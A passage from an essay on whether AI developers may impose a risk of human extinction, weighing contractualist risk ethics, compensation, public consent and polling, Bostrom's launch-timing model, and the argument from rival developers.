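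The calculation assumes that people care only about how long they live. Someone who also cares whether her children live, or whether humanity survives, would want much more in return. Hansson requires a fair system as well as a good bargain. No arrangement now guarantees the farmer a share of the medicines or wealth that AI may produce, so it is hard to see how developers could pass Hansson's test. If governments guaranteed everyone a fair share and the risk were really one in a million, they might pass. At a one-in-ten risk, they could pass only if AI gave extraordinary benefits to everyone, including the young and healthy.

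### Judging before or after the outcome

Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare individuals' complaints one at a time without adding them up, so a million headaches cannot outweigh one death. The theory is hard to apply to risks, because a person's complaint looks small before the outcome is known and may look enormous afterwards.

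*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) argues for judging risks ex ante, by each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Frick imagines a million children who will all die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would certainly save every child but leave each with a paralyzed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9 percent chance of complete recovery and a 0.1 percent chance of death. If every child got the riskier vaccine, about 1,000 would die, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Frick thinks a parent who cared only about one child could reasonably choose the riskier vaccine for that child. Since it offers every child the better prospect, no child has a complaint in advance that should stop its use.

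If the chance of extinction is one in a million, this view restricts AI developers very little. Each person has the same small complaint as Jones, and since complaints do not add up, it doesn't matter that 8.2 billion people share it. If AI would lengthen everyone's life by an hour, nobody who cared only about living longer would have a complaint, despite the 8,200 expected deaths. McCarthy's theory and Frick's therefore disagree most when the risk to each person is low and the number of people is huge. They agree much more when the risk is one in ten, because the girl with 75 years to live can then object strongly unless AI benefits her greatly.

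In the case of the poisonous chemical, if Smith had to choose between the pond and the river, a contractualist who judges risks ex ante would tell him to use the river, because nobody downstream has as strong a complaint as Bloggs. But the expected number of deaths from using the river is one, 100,000 times as many as from using the pond. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* argues that judging ex ante has consequences that contractualists would find very hard to accept, and concludes that they should judge risks after the outcome, or ex post.

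A contractualist who judges ex post considers the complaints of the people who lose. In Frick's example, the 1,000 children who die have a much stronger complaint than any child with a paralyzed leg. But road traffic is also certain to kill somebody, and that person's death is a much greater loss than a longer journey would be for anyone else. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends judging ex post but has to address the objection that this approach seems to forbid many valuable activities that most people think permissible.

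Extinction makes this problem worse. If everyone dies, everyone has the strongest possible complaint, and if that complaint counts in full however unlikely the disaster, even a one-in-a-billion chance is too much and the Paralysis Problem returns. A contractualist could instead give the complaint less weight the less likely it is that anyone will die. But then a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is easier to justify than traffic that is certain to kill about 8,200 people, even though each person's risk is the same. That seems backwards, because extinction would be a far greater loss.

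*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a different ex ante view, on which a person's complaint weakens as the objective chance of harm falls, but not because people are unsure whether harm will occur. Before someone tosses a fair coin, the objective chance of heads is one in two. After it has landed under her hand, the result is fixed, though she may still call the chance one in two because she hasn't looked. A 10 percent estimate of the danger from an AI model may be more like the covered coin, because the training method may already settle whether the model will be dangerous. The estimate would then reflect its makers' ignorance, and if the model is going to kill everyone, each person would have an almost undiminished complaint. But as with Thomson's view, developers can't know in advance what this view implies about their model.

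### Why compensation fails if everyone dies

We tolerate many everyday risks partly because victims can collect damages. If a driver injures you, the driver's insurer pays. McCarthy thinks most risks should work this way. If you are guaranteed full compensation for any harm, bearing the risk leaves you no worse off in expectation. The rule is also cheap, because a one in 10,000 risk requires payment in about one in 10,000 cases instead of every time. Its biggest advantage is that nobody has to know how likely the harm was.

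That last advantage would be especially useful with AI, because people disagree so much about the probability. But a guarantee to pay after human extinction is worthless, since nobody would be left to pay or to receive the money. The guarantee would probably also fail in a much smaller disaster. At $10 million a life, a disaster that killed one million people would cost $10 trillion, more than any company could pay.

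Nozick suggests a way for people to benefit while alive from compensation for their own deaths. Someone whose estate would be paid if he were killed can sell the right to that payment to a firm that buys many such rights. This works for road deaths, because the firm survives to collect when some of its customers die. It would not work for human extinction, because nobody would buy a right to collect after everyone has died.

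Nozick also asks whether society may forbid a risky act to people who have neither the money nor the insurance to cover the harm. He is torn, because such a rule would stop many people who would never have hurt anyone, but he asks why some people should have to bear the costs of other people's freedom. No developer, however rich, can have enough money or insurance to cover a risk of extinction.

The remaining option is to pay everyone before taking the risk. Suppose each person would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, which matches the figure of $10 million a life. Paying 8.2 billion people would cost $82 billion. At the same rate, a one-in-ten-thousand risk would cost $8.2 trillion, and a one-in-ten risk would cost $8.2 quadrillion, or around 70 times what the world produces in a year. Even that is too low, because few people would accept $1 million for a one-in-ten chance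 that they and everyone they know will die. The company would also have to know the probability to calculate the payments.

Developers could offer benefits such as cheap medicine instead of cash, but they would then have to show that these benefits reach everyone and are large enough, which is much the same as passing Hansson's test. Payment also doesn't replace consent. Nozick argues that negotiation between the two sides is the best way to find a fair price for crossing someone's boundary, and some people might refuse any price.

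## Whether the public has consented, and who could consent for it

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. A patient who agrees to an operation gives up her claim not to be cut, and if she dies of a complication she knew about, the surgeon has not violated her rights. If everyone had agreed to the risks of frontier AI in this way, developers would not infringe anyone's rights by building it.

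A patient's consent to an operation counts only if she has a fair idea of the danger and is free to refuse, and it covers only that operation. Someone who claims the public has accepted the risk of AI could point to the number of people who use it, the elected governments that allow it, or opinion polls. Some campaigners would instead seek consent through a future vote by all of humanity.

### Using AI

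Some people say that the public consents to what AI companies are doing by using their products. Sigal Samuel, a reporter at Vox, disputed this in October 2024. She accepts that many of the 100 million people actively using ChatGPT two months after its launch really liked it. But she thinks much of the public does not know the drawbacks, such as how much energy the systems use. She also thinks people often feel forced to use technology they dislike, as she does with the social network X because her job seems to require it. Even if using a chatbot counts as consent to that chatbot, it is not consent to the larger project of building a machine that surpasses people.

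Samuel's last answer is the best. A customer who buys fireworks accepts the risk of burning her hand, but does not agree to let the factory store enough gunpowder to destroy the town. The point about pressure is weaker, since many people drive only because there is no bus, and we still say they accept the ordinary risks of driving. As for costs, a user asked to accept a risk of death would need to know about that risk much more than about the electricity.

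The argument from use also leaves out everyone who doesn't use AI, though they too would die if a system killed everyone. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 52 percent of voters said they used AI rarely, if at all.

People can also use AI without being happy about where it is going. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 48 percent of daily users are worried about AI, almost the same share as among all Americans. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative. People can consent to something that worries them, so these surveys don't prove that users object. But they make it hard to treat having a chatbot account as consent.

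### Elected governments

A developer might argue instead that voters choose their governments, and that these governments could stop frontier AI but have decided to allow it. (This is a reconstruction, not any company's stated position.) Democracies often expose people to risks they voted against. When a government approves a new airport, the people under the flight path bear a small risk that a plane will crash on them, and most of us think a fair decision binds those who lost.

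But somebody decides to build an airport, usually after hearing objections, while a government that has passed no law against frontier AI may not have got round to deciding. Elections are also a poor guide to what voters think about AI, because people vote on many issues at once and may not like any party's position on this one. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 39 percent of American adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026), and 67 percent disapproved of President Trump's handling of it (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Trump opposes slowing AI development because he fears that China will gain an advantage.

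Some elected politicians want to refuse the risk on the public's behalf. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that on 8 September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and that US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation. Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns for such bans. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes another member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who wants to pause advanced AI as well as ban superintelligence. These few bills and speeches show that the question is still open in both countries, but they do not amount to a refusal by the public.

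The companies have not held a vote either, although in 2016 Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* quotes the promise and says that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked for the public's opinion. That is a little unfair, because in 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot, and OpenAI paid for experiments in public input. But in those projects the companies asked how a model should behave, not whether they should build more powerful ones.

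### What the polls say

In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults, 64 percent described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27 percent as "about right" and 8 percent as "too slow". The poll ran from 24 to 28 September 2026 and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 17 to 23 February that asked a similar question but also let people answer "not sure". Sixty-three percent said "too quickly", 19 percent "at about the right pace" and 2 percent "too slowly", while 16 percent were not sure. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, but the comparison suggests that some people who call the pace about right have no firm view.

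"Too fast" is also a broad answer. Elmore would give it, but so would someone who wants companies to release a new model every eight months instead of every six. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but very few wanted to stop it. This is probably the best recent evidence against the claim that the public wants a general pause.

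The Future of Life Institute (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. In its longer analysis, the Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. These findings are compatible with the CBS result, because someone can want ordinary AI to keep improving slowly and still want nobody to build a superhuman system.

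Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits the 64 percent into 34 percent who would accept superhuman AI once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, and 30 percent who thought it should never exist. Nearly half of the 64 percent would therefore oppose it even if it were proven safe.

The Institute campaigns for a ban, and few people would tell a pollster that they want a dangerous machine before anyone has shown it to be safe. Its presentation of the results also calls for caution. Its president, Max Tegmark, says in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5 percent who liked the status quo from 100, so the other 95 percent would include people who wanted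 rapid development with more regulation and people who had no opinion.

Results varied with the question in 2023 too. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49 percent of Americans thought AI development was too fast, while 72 percent told another pollster they preferred to slow it down. The research group Rethink Priorities estimated in an early survey that 70 percent wanted AI regulated much as the government regulates drugs, yet 72 percent worried about AI little or not at all in daily life.

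### Whether people know what they would be accepting

These polls don't make clear how many people have the risk of death in mind. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, and 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. The poll did not define "high". A person who put the chance of extinction at 5 percent, the median answer among AI researchers in 2023, might well say the risk wasn't high and still refuse to accept it.

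Other Americans expect AI to affect their lives a little (26 percent) or not at all (12 percent), according to a poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026 (YouGov, 2026). They may be right. But if they told a pollster that development was going at about the right speed, they would not be agreeing to a serious chance of being killed, because they don't think there is one.

Ignorance of the risk invalidates consent, but not refusal. A surgeon may not rely on the consent of a patient who didn't know the danger. If a patient refuses an operation because she has misunderstood it, the surgeon can try to change her mind, but he may not operate unless she agrees. So if most people had no idea of the risk from AI, even a large majority in favor of it would not show that the public consents, though a badly informed refusal would still count.

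The polls therefore matter less to the rights argument than campaigners often suggest. Campaigners who make that argument do not need a majority against AI, because developers lack a person's consent until that person gives it. The polls matter more to the argument that governments should halt AI because the people want it, which is weakened by the public's ignorance and the vagueness of "too fast".

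Public opinion also changes. Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes to AI cooled in 2026 after improving for two years. People who had agreed to a system might change their minds, but they could no longer withdraw their consent if developers had lost control of it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made public support a formal demand of the campaign against superintelligence. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that the work will be safe and stay under control, and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 that the campaign group Ekō collected. The signatures show that many people object, but a petition can't show what everyone else thinks.

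The statement does not specify how much support would be "strong", how to measure it, or whether the public is that of one country or of the world. "Buy-in" is also weaker than "consent", since a company can win it with a good advertising campaign. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, recalls hearing people at the company say that they needed to sell the public on highly capable AI, or the public would be angry and not let them build it.

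Under the statement, the prohibition would stay until the public wants superintelligence and scientists agree that it is safe. The public could not lift it just by voting to accept the risk. The prohibition would also stay if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public still didn't want it. The right not to be killed cannot explain the need for public support in that case, because a system that really was safe would not threaten anyone's life. The public might have other good reasons to refuse, such as wanting to keep control of its own future.

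### A worldwide vote

Elmore leaves that possibility open. She told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that people should first try everything that doesn't require building the models, perhaps for a century. If humanity then chose the risk in a "truly representative" vote, she would feel a lot better about going ahead, though she doesn't say the vote would make it right. She also thinks that executives have an unusually high appetite for risk, and that most people, if they understood this gamble, would say nothing could make it acceptable.

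A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum made a similar concession. He thought a substantial risk of AI violently taking power from people could be acceptable if they broadly consented to it in exchange for the benefits, though he doubted that they had. The person he was arguing with replied that consent makes sense for individuals but not for a whole society. Society never consented to agriculture or the industrial revolution, he said, so he preferred to weigh harms and benefits.

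He is right that nobody held a vote on farming, but a society's inability to consent to something doesn't mean that anyone may do it without consent. A surgeon who cannot ask an unconscious patient for permission may do what her health urgently requires, but may not try out an interesting new operation.

The first commenter then proposed a smaller vote, in which 100 people chosen at random from everyone who can read and speak English would question experts for several months and decide how much risk to accept. The critic expected such a group to let AI continue at roughly its current pace, perhaps a little slower and with more regulation. But he doubted that its verdict would change his mind even if it favored a pause, because he thought a few months was too short to master the subject. He compared AI policy to vaccine policy, which we leave to people with doctorates.

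Experts can say how dangerous a vaccine or an AI system is, but they have no special authority over how much danger other people should accept. A doctor who knows far more medicine than her patient still needs the patient's permission. The random group of 100 people would be a good way to find out what informed people think, much better than a telephone poll. But the group could not consent for the rest of the world unless the rest of the world had authorized it to.

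### What a majority can and cannot do

Suppose ten friends are staying in a cabin and nine want to play Russian roulette. The group votes that all ten must play. The tenth had an equal vote, but he still has every right to refuse. His right not to be killed belongs to him, so the others can't waive it for him.

Democracies sometimes expose unwilling people to a serious chance of death. A country under attack may conscript soldiers who voted against the war, and many people think this can be justified. The justification is the danger of defeat and a fair way of deciding who must fight, not the conscripts' consent. A worldwide vote for AI would likewise not remove the rights of those who voted no. It might help to justify infringing them, because if someone has to decide for everyone, a fair vote is a better method than leaving it to the directors of a few companies. But the vote would be only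 part of a justification, and the greater the risk to those who refused, the stronger the other reasons would have to be.

Even if a worldwide vote passed clearly, most people might not have consented. About 2.4 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people are under 18. If every adult voted and 60 percent said yes, about 2.3 billion adults would have voted no and the 2.4 billion children would have had no vote. Together they make up 57 percent of humanity.

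Parents can consent to only some risks on their children's behalf. Under American rules on medical research, a parent can normally enroll a child in a seriously risky study only if it might benefit that child and its balance of risk and benefit is at least as good as that of the alternatives. A parent whose child is dying of a disease that only advanced AI might cure in time could reasonably accept a great deal of risk. The parents of a healthy girl with 75 years ahead of her would have to consider whether she would do better to wait for a safer system, and she probably would.

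The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies but only about 4 percent of the world's population. If Congress voted to accept the risk, it would have no authority to accept it for people in countries with no AI industry, such as Chad. American voters are divided over whether their government should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation (51 percent) or act independently (49 percent), according to a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters from 15 to 18 May 2026.

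The United Nations could not easily hold the truly representative vote that Elmore has in mind. In its General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, and India, with more than 1.4 billion, each have one vote, and many members are not democracies. A vote of individuals would be fairer, but dictators could still falsify the results in their countries.

### Whether everyone would have a veto

Samuel ends her argument with a Roman proverb, that what touches all should be decided by all. The rule originally applied to guardians who shared responsibility for a child, and it required all of them to approve certain decisions. That works for three guardians, but if only one person in a million objected to a new technology, 8,200 people worldwide would object. A rule that required everyone's consent would therefore have stopped railways and vaccines.

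This objection is not decisive, because some risks do not need consent. Making toast does not require it, and on Hansson's view neither does driving. A developer might not need consent either if its model were no more dangerous to each person than a neighbor's toaster.

When the chance of death is one in ten, giving each person a veto no longer seems absurd. Patients can already refuse surgery, even when the surgeon is sure they are making a mistake. But a surgeon can respect one patient's refusal and still operate on others, whereas a developer can't limit a risk of extinction to volunteers. Among billions of people, someone will certainly refuse. A developer who imposes a risk this large therefore can't defend it by saying that the public agreed, and has to show that something else justifies exposing the people who refused.

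## Whether lives lost to delay, or rivals who would build anyway, can justify the risk

A developer that can't claim everyone's consent might accept that people have a right not to have others impose a serious risk of death on them, but argue that something else outweighs that right and justifies going ahead. One common argument is that advanced AI could cure disease, so a pause would let people die whom AI would have saved. Another is that less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway, so a careful developer that stopped would make everyone less safe.

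### Bostrom's case against a long wait

Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of the argument from delay in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous heart operation, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI often do. The patient may die during the operation, but without it his disease will soon kill him. About 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously.

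Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left and that a launch that goes badly kills everyone at once. If the launch goes well, he assumes new medicine will keep everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. People could then expect to live about another 1,400 years. If x is the probability of disaster, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when x is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

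Bostrom has said he means only that launching at a 97 percent risk would raise life expectancy on these assumptions, not that such a risk is acceptable. His next model adds the option of waiting while safety researchers reduce the risk, though some people die of ordinary causes before the launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which research shrinks the risk. His equations imply that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). Before then, waiting another year reduces the risk enough to make up for the deaths during that year.

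The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting times for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| How much of the remaining risk research removes each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
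| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the model, launching at once is often best when progress in reducing the risk is very slow, because waiting achieves so little. Fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under the formula is when there is still about a 19 percent chance of killing everyone.

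Bostrom then adds complications, such as people caring less about years in the distant future and being reluctant to gamble with the life they have. In the models he considers most realistic, safety research goes fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. The best plan in these models is often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely. This plan is close to the surgical pause that Elmore rejects, and the pause would come too late if, as she fears, the system is dangerous as soon as it exists.

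### How much depends on the assumptions

Bostrom's death rate makes waiting look deadlier than it is. He gives everyone a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so that people live another 40 years on average. In reality, the risk is low for the young and high for the old. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. In the model, 2.5 percent die in the first year.

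If we put the real death rate into Bostrom's formula and let research remove a tenth of the risk each year, the risk at which launching becomes the best choice falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Starting from a 20 percent risk, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years, though it would be somewhat shorter in practice because the people now alive will get older. Bostrom's later models are less sensitive to the death rate because he assumes that safety research soon yields less and less. When he supposes that deaths before the launch become very rare, the best pauses get longer, but not dramatically.

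The model also counts only people who already exist. In a 2003 essay, Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters far more than speeding up technology, because extinction would rule out an enormous number of future lives. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not endorse counting only existing people, all things considered, but that this view may be part of the truth and is worth working out. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept even more.

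Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, has a different reason for leaving future people out. AI systems that killed everyone could build their own civilization, whereas an asteroid that did so might leave a dead planet. So he thinks AI threatens the eight billion people now alive, not the whole future of intelligent life. On his view, effective altruists' usual case for delay depends on favoring the human species, though it looks like a simple concern for everyone's welfare. He accepts that a consistent case for delay is possible, for example if AI systems would not be conscious in a way that matters morally.

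The rights argument does not have to settle this dispute, because the eight billion people Barnett and Bostrom count are the same people whose right not to be killed is at stake. But Bostrom measures only how long and how well they live. One reader objected that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. The reader added that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, a planner makes the decision instead of the patient. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably does decide, and that analyzing the odds can help him.

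In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström shows how a patient might disagree with the planner. He is 58, so on Bostrom's account he has more reason than a young person to want an early launch. But he finds the case for speeding up abhorrent in present circumstances, and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

### What a year's delay would have to achieve

Suppose AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to about 62 million deaths. If the delay also reduced the chance of extinction, the expected number of lives saved among the 8.2 billion people now alive would be 8.2 billion multiplied by the reduction. This would equal 62 million if the reduction were about 0.76 percentage points. So a year's pause that lowered the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9 percent would be expected to save more lives than the delay would lose, but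 a pause that lowered it only to 9.5 percent would not.

If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would result in 6.2 million more deaths, and the reduction in extinction risk needed to justify the delay would fall to 0.076 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 1,300. If we instead counted years of life, and assumed that the people AI saved would each live ten more years while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the break-even reduction would be about 0.019 percentage points.

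Barnett would accept a one-year delay that made extinction ten percentage points less likely, but not a ten-year delay that made it one point less likely. He says nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived would die during those ten years. His figure is too high, since about 620 million people die in a decade at the current rate. If AI would have saved all of them, a ten-year delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by 7.6 points to make up for their deaths, so Barnett is right that one point would not be enough. But if AI would have saved only a tenth of them, 0.76 points would be enough, and the ten-year delay he rejects would be worth accepting.

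The lives lost to a pause are the deaths that the paused systems would have prevented, not all 62 million deaths that occur each year. There are good reasons to think the number would be well below 62 million a year, at least at first. Malaria and tuberculosis still kill almost two million people a year, although doctors can treat both, so inventing a cure does not ensure that it reaches everyone. Most proposals for a pause would also let people keep using existing AI and building narrow systems for medicine.

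Barnett doubts that narrow systems could cure most diseases. He points out that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI machines in hospitals, because the machines also depended on other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. He expects general-purpose AI workers to help most because they could build up all the industries that a cure requires. He also says that the same qualities make these systems both useful and dangerous. If so, people who expect AI to abolish most disease should not be too confident that it is harmless.

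The other unknown is how much safer a pause would make AI. Barnett thinks it would help very little, because people made airplanes, elevators and anesthesia safer by using them and fixing what went wrong. If researchers learned nothing useful during a pause, the delay would lead to deaths without saving anyone, unless it gave governments time to make rules that reduced the risk.

### Killing people and failing to save them

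These calculations treat a death from AI and a death from cancer alike, but a defender of the public's rights would not. Suppose a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon may not do it. The visitor has a claim-right not to be killed, while the patients have at most a claim to help, which doesn't include killing someone else to save them. In the same way, if AI kills people, its developers will have killed them, or at least played a large part in it, whereas people who die of cancer during a pause will have been killed by the disease.

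This distinction raises the number of lives that AI must save to justify the risk, but it doesn't have to make the numbers irrelevant. If it takes ten saved lives to justify one killing, then even if AI would end all deaths, a year's pause would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by at least 0.076 percentage points, rather than 0.76. Someone who thought that no number of saved lives could justify a killing would not need the calculation, but would have to explain why it is permissible to drive an ambulance when doing so risks killing someone.

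The transplant comparison is imperfect because the visitor gains nothing from his own death, whereas AI might benefit most of the people it endangers. Bostrom's heart patient also stands to benefit from the risk, but the patient can refuse the operation, while nobody can refuse a risk of extinction. The benefits of AI would also be uneven. Bostrom says that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than healthy, comfortable people. If developers chose the date that suited the sick, a healthy child might still benefit from AI, but she would bear extra risk so that other people could live longer, which would put her partly in the visitor's position.

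### Stopping a rescuer by force

In the online debate about Bostrom's paper, one participant argued that a pause would harm people, not merely fail to save them. If he had cancer and someone blocked the development of a cure until it was too late, he would say that person had harmed him. His opponent answered that people sue a factory whose chemicals gave them cancer, but nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before she would have found a cure.

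The first participant then imagined someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop him from saving a patient. The patient dies, and it seems clear that the person with the gun harmed her. He argued that a government that forcibly stops AI companies from speeding up medicine likewise harms the people the new treatments would have saved.

He is right that an enforced pause is not like a scientist's retirement. A company that chooses to stop is like the retiring scientist, but a government that forces it to stop is preventing a rescue, which can be as bad as killing. If a stranger throws a rope to a drowning swimmer and you cut it, you can't excuse yourself by saying that the water killed her. She has a complaint against you even if she had no right to the stranger's rope. In the same way, people could have a complaint against an enforced pause even if, as the opponent argued, they have no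 right to the fruits of scientists' labor.

The surgeon at gunpoint also differs from an AI developer in that his operation endangers only his patient. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined people driving to rescue five others from the rising tide. A man is trapped on the road, and they can get through only by running him over. Foot thought that they must not. Suppose a police officer stops the rescuers by force, and the five drown. She does not wrong the five, because they had no claim to a rescue that would kill the man.

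Foot's road is a better analogy for a government pause than either the retired scientist or the surgeon at gunpoint, because it includes both the use of force and the danger to other people. But to fit AI, we have to suppose that nobody knows whether the man is on the road. An officer who blocked the road over a one-in-a-billion chance that he was there would be much like the person who threatened the surgeon, but if the chance were one in ten, she would be right to block it, at least until somebody could look. The argument from delay therefore still depends on how large the risk from AI is.

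The analogy also limits what a government may do. If there is a safe way round, the officer must let the rescuers take it, which is a reason to exempt medical AI from a pause if it does not endanger the public. If she keeps the road closed after the man has gone, she wrongs the people who are drowning. Similarly, people whose lives AI could have saved have a much stronger complaint about a needlessly long pause than a company that has lost money.

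### What careful developers say about their rivals

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could be less safe.

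A rule of this kind is least likely to stop anyone when a race is close. If two companies are level and each will pause only when well ahead, neither will pause, however dangerous their models are. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using up its lead on extra precautions, but he says it is unclear who is ahead now and that any lead is only a few months.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, applied similar reasoning to his own career in a November 2025 essay about joining Anthropic. He wrote that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He thought that Anthropic itself might play an important part in such a disaster, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He took the job anyway,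 to help shape the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude.

Elmore called Carlsmith a sellout. But he did not claim that Anthropic has a right to endanger people, and he said he supports efforts to prevent any company from being able to do so. He could consistently believe that the whole race is wrong and that, while it continues, his work makes disaster less likely. Whether that justifies taking part depends on what kind of duty a right imposes.

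### Never violating a right, or minimizing violations

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, a chemist, badly needs work, and a colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will do the research with more enthusiasm. Someone who cares only about results should tell George to take the job. Williams thought this advice missed an important point, that George is responsible for his own actions in a way he is not for the other chemist's.

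Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* makes the same distinction about rights. If we treat rights as a goal, we should minimize the total number of violations, even if this means committing some ourselves. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". His example is punishing an innocent man to calm a mob that would otherwise kill many people. If rights are constraints on what each of us may do, punishing the man is wrong, even though refusing leads to more violations by others.

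A careful AI company that justifies building by pointing to its rivals treats the right not to be killed as a goal. It argues that people will be at risk whatever it does, and at less risk if it builds. If the right is instead a constraint on what each company may do, the company may not impose a risk just because someone else would impose a larger one. Similarly, a man who expects burglars to rob his neighbor may not rob her first, even if he would take less.

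But the constraint is harder to defend when breaking it makes the victims themselves safer. In another of Williams's examples, Jim, a traveler, finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. Their captain offers to let the other 19 go if Jim shoots one, and the captives beg him to accept. Williams thought Jim probably should accept. Since nobody knows which captive Jim would choose, each has a 19 in 20 chance of surviving if he accepts and no chance if he refuses.

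If a careful developer did lower everyone's risk, the public would be more like Jim's captives than the innocent man who faces the mob. It would be odd for people to insist on a right whose only effect was to make their deaths more likely. The argument from rivals can therefore justify a developer's unilateral decision to keep building, but only if the developer is right that its work makes people safer.

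### Whether a careful developer makes people safer

Suppose a reckless company's system would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a careful company's system a 5 percent chance (both figures are invented). If only one of them will build, the public is better off with the careful one. Jim's choice is like this, because if he shoots one captive, the captain won't shoot any.

But a careful company usually joins a race without removing anyone from it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and OpenAI kept building. If both companies build and the dangers are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 percent, compared with 10 percent if the careful company had stayed out. To bring the total back to 10 percent, the careful company would have to reduce the danger from its rival's system to about 5.3 percent. It might do this by sharing its safety research, persuading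 governments to pass better laws, or using its own AI to defend against the rival's.

A careful company might help in all these ways, but it might also make its rivals hurry or give them ideas for more capable models. Nobody can measure well whether it does more good than harm, and the company has a strong financial reason to believe that it does. Its rivals can make the same argument. If three companies each believe that they are the most careful, all three will keep building, and each will cite the other two as a reason.

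Carlsmith's decision to work at Anthropic differs from Anthropic's decision to build AI, because he can take a job that someone else would have filled without adding a company to the race. If he makes Claude safer than the next candidate would have, and does not help Anthropic build more capable models sooner, his work may reduce the danger even if it would have been better for Anthropic not to exist. The argument that others would do the work anyway can therefore justify his decision even if it does not justify Anthropic's.

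### Why an enforced pause for everyone is different

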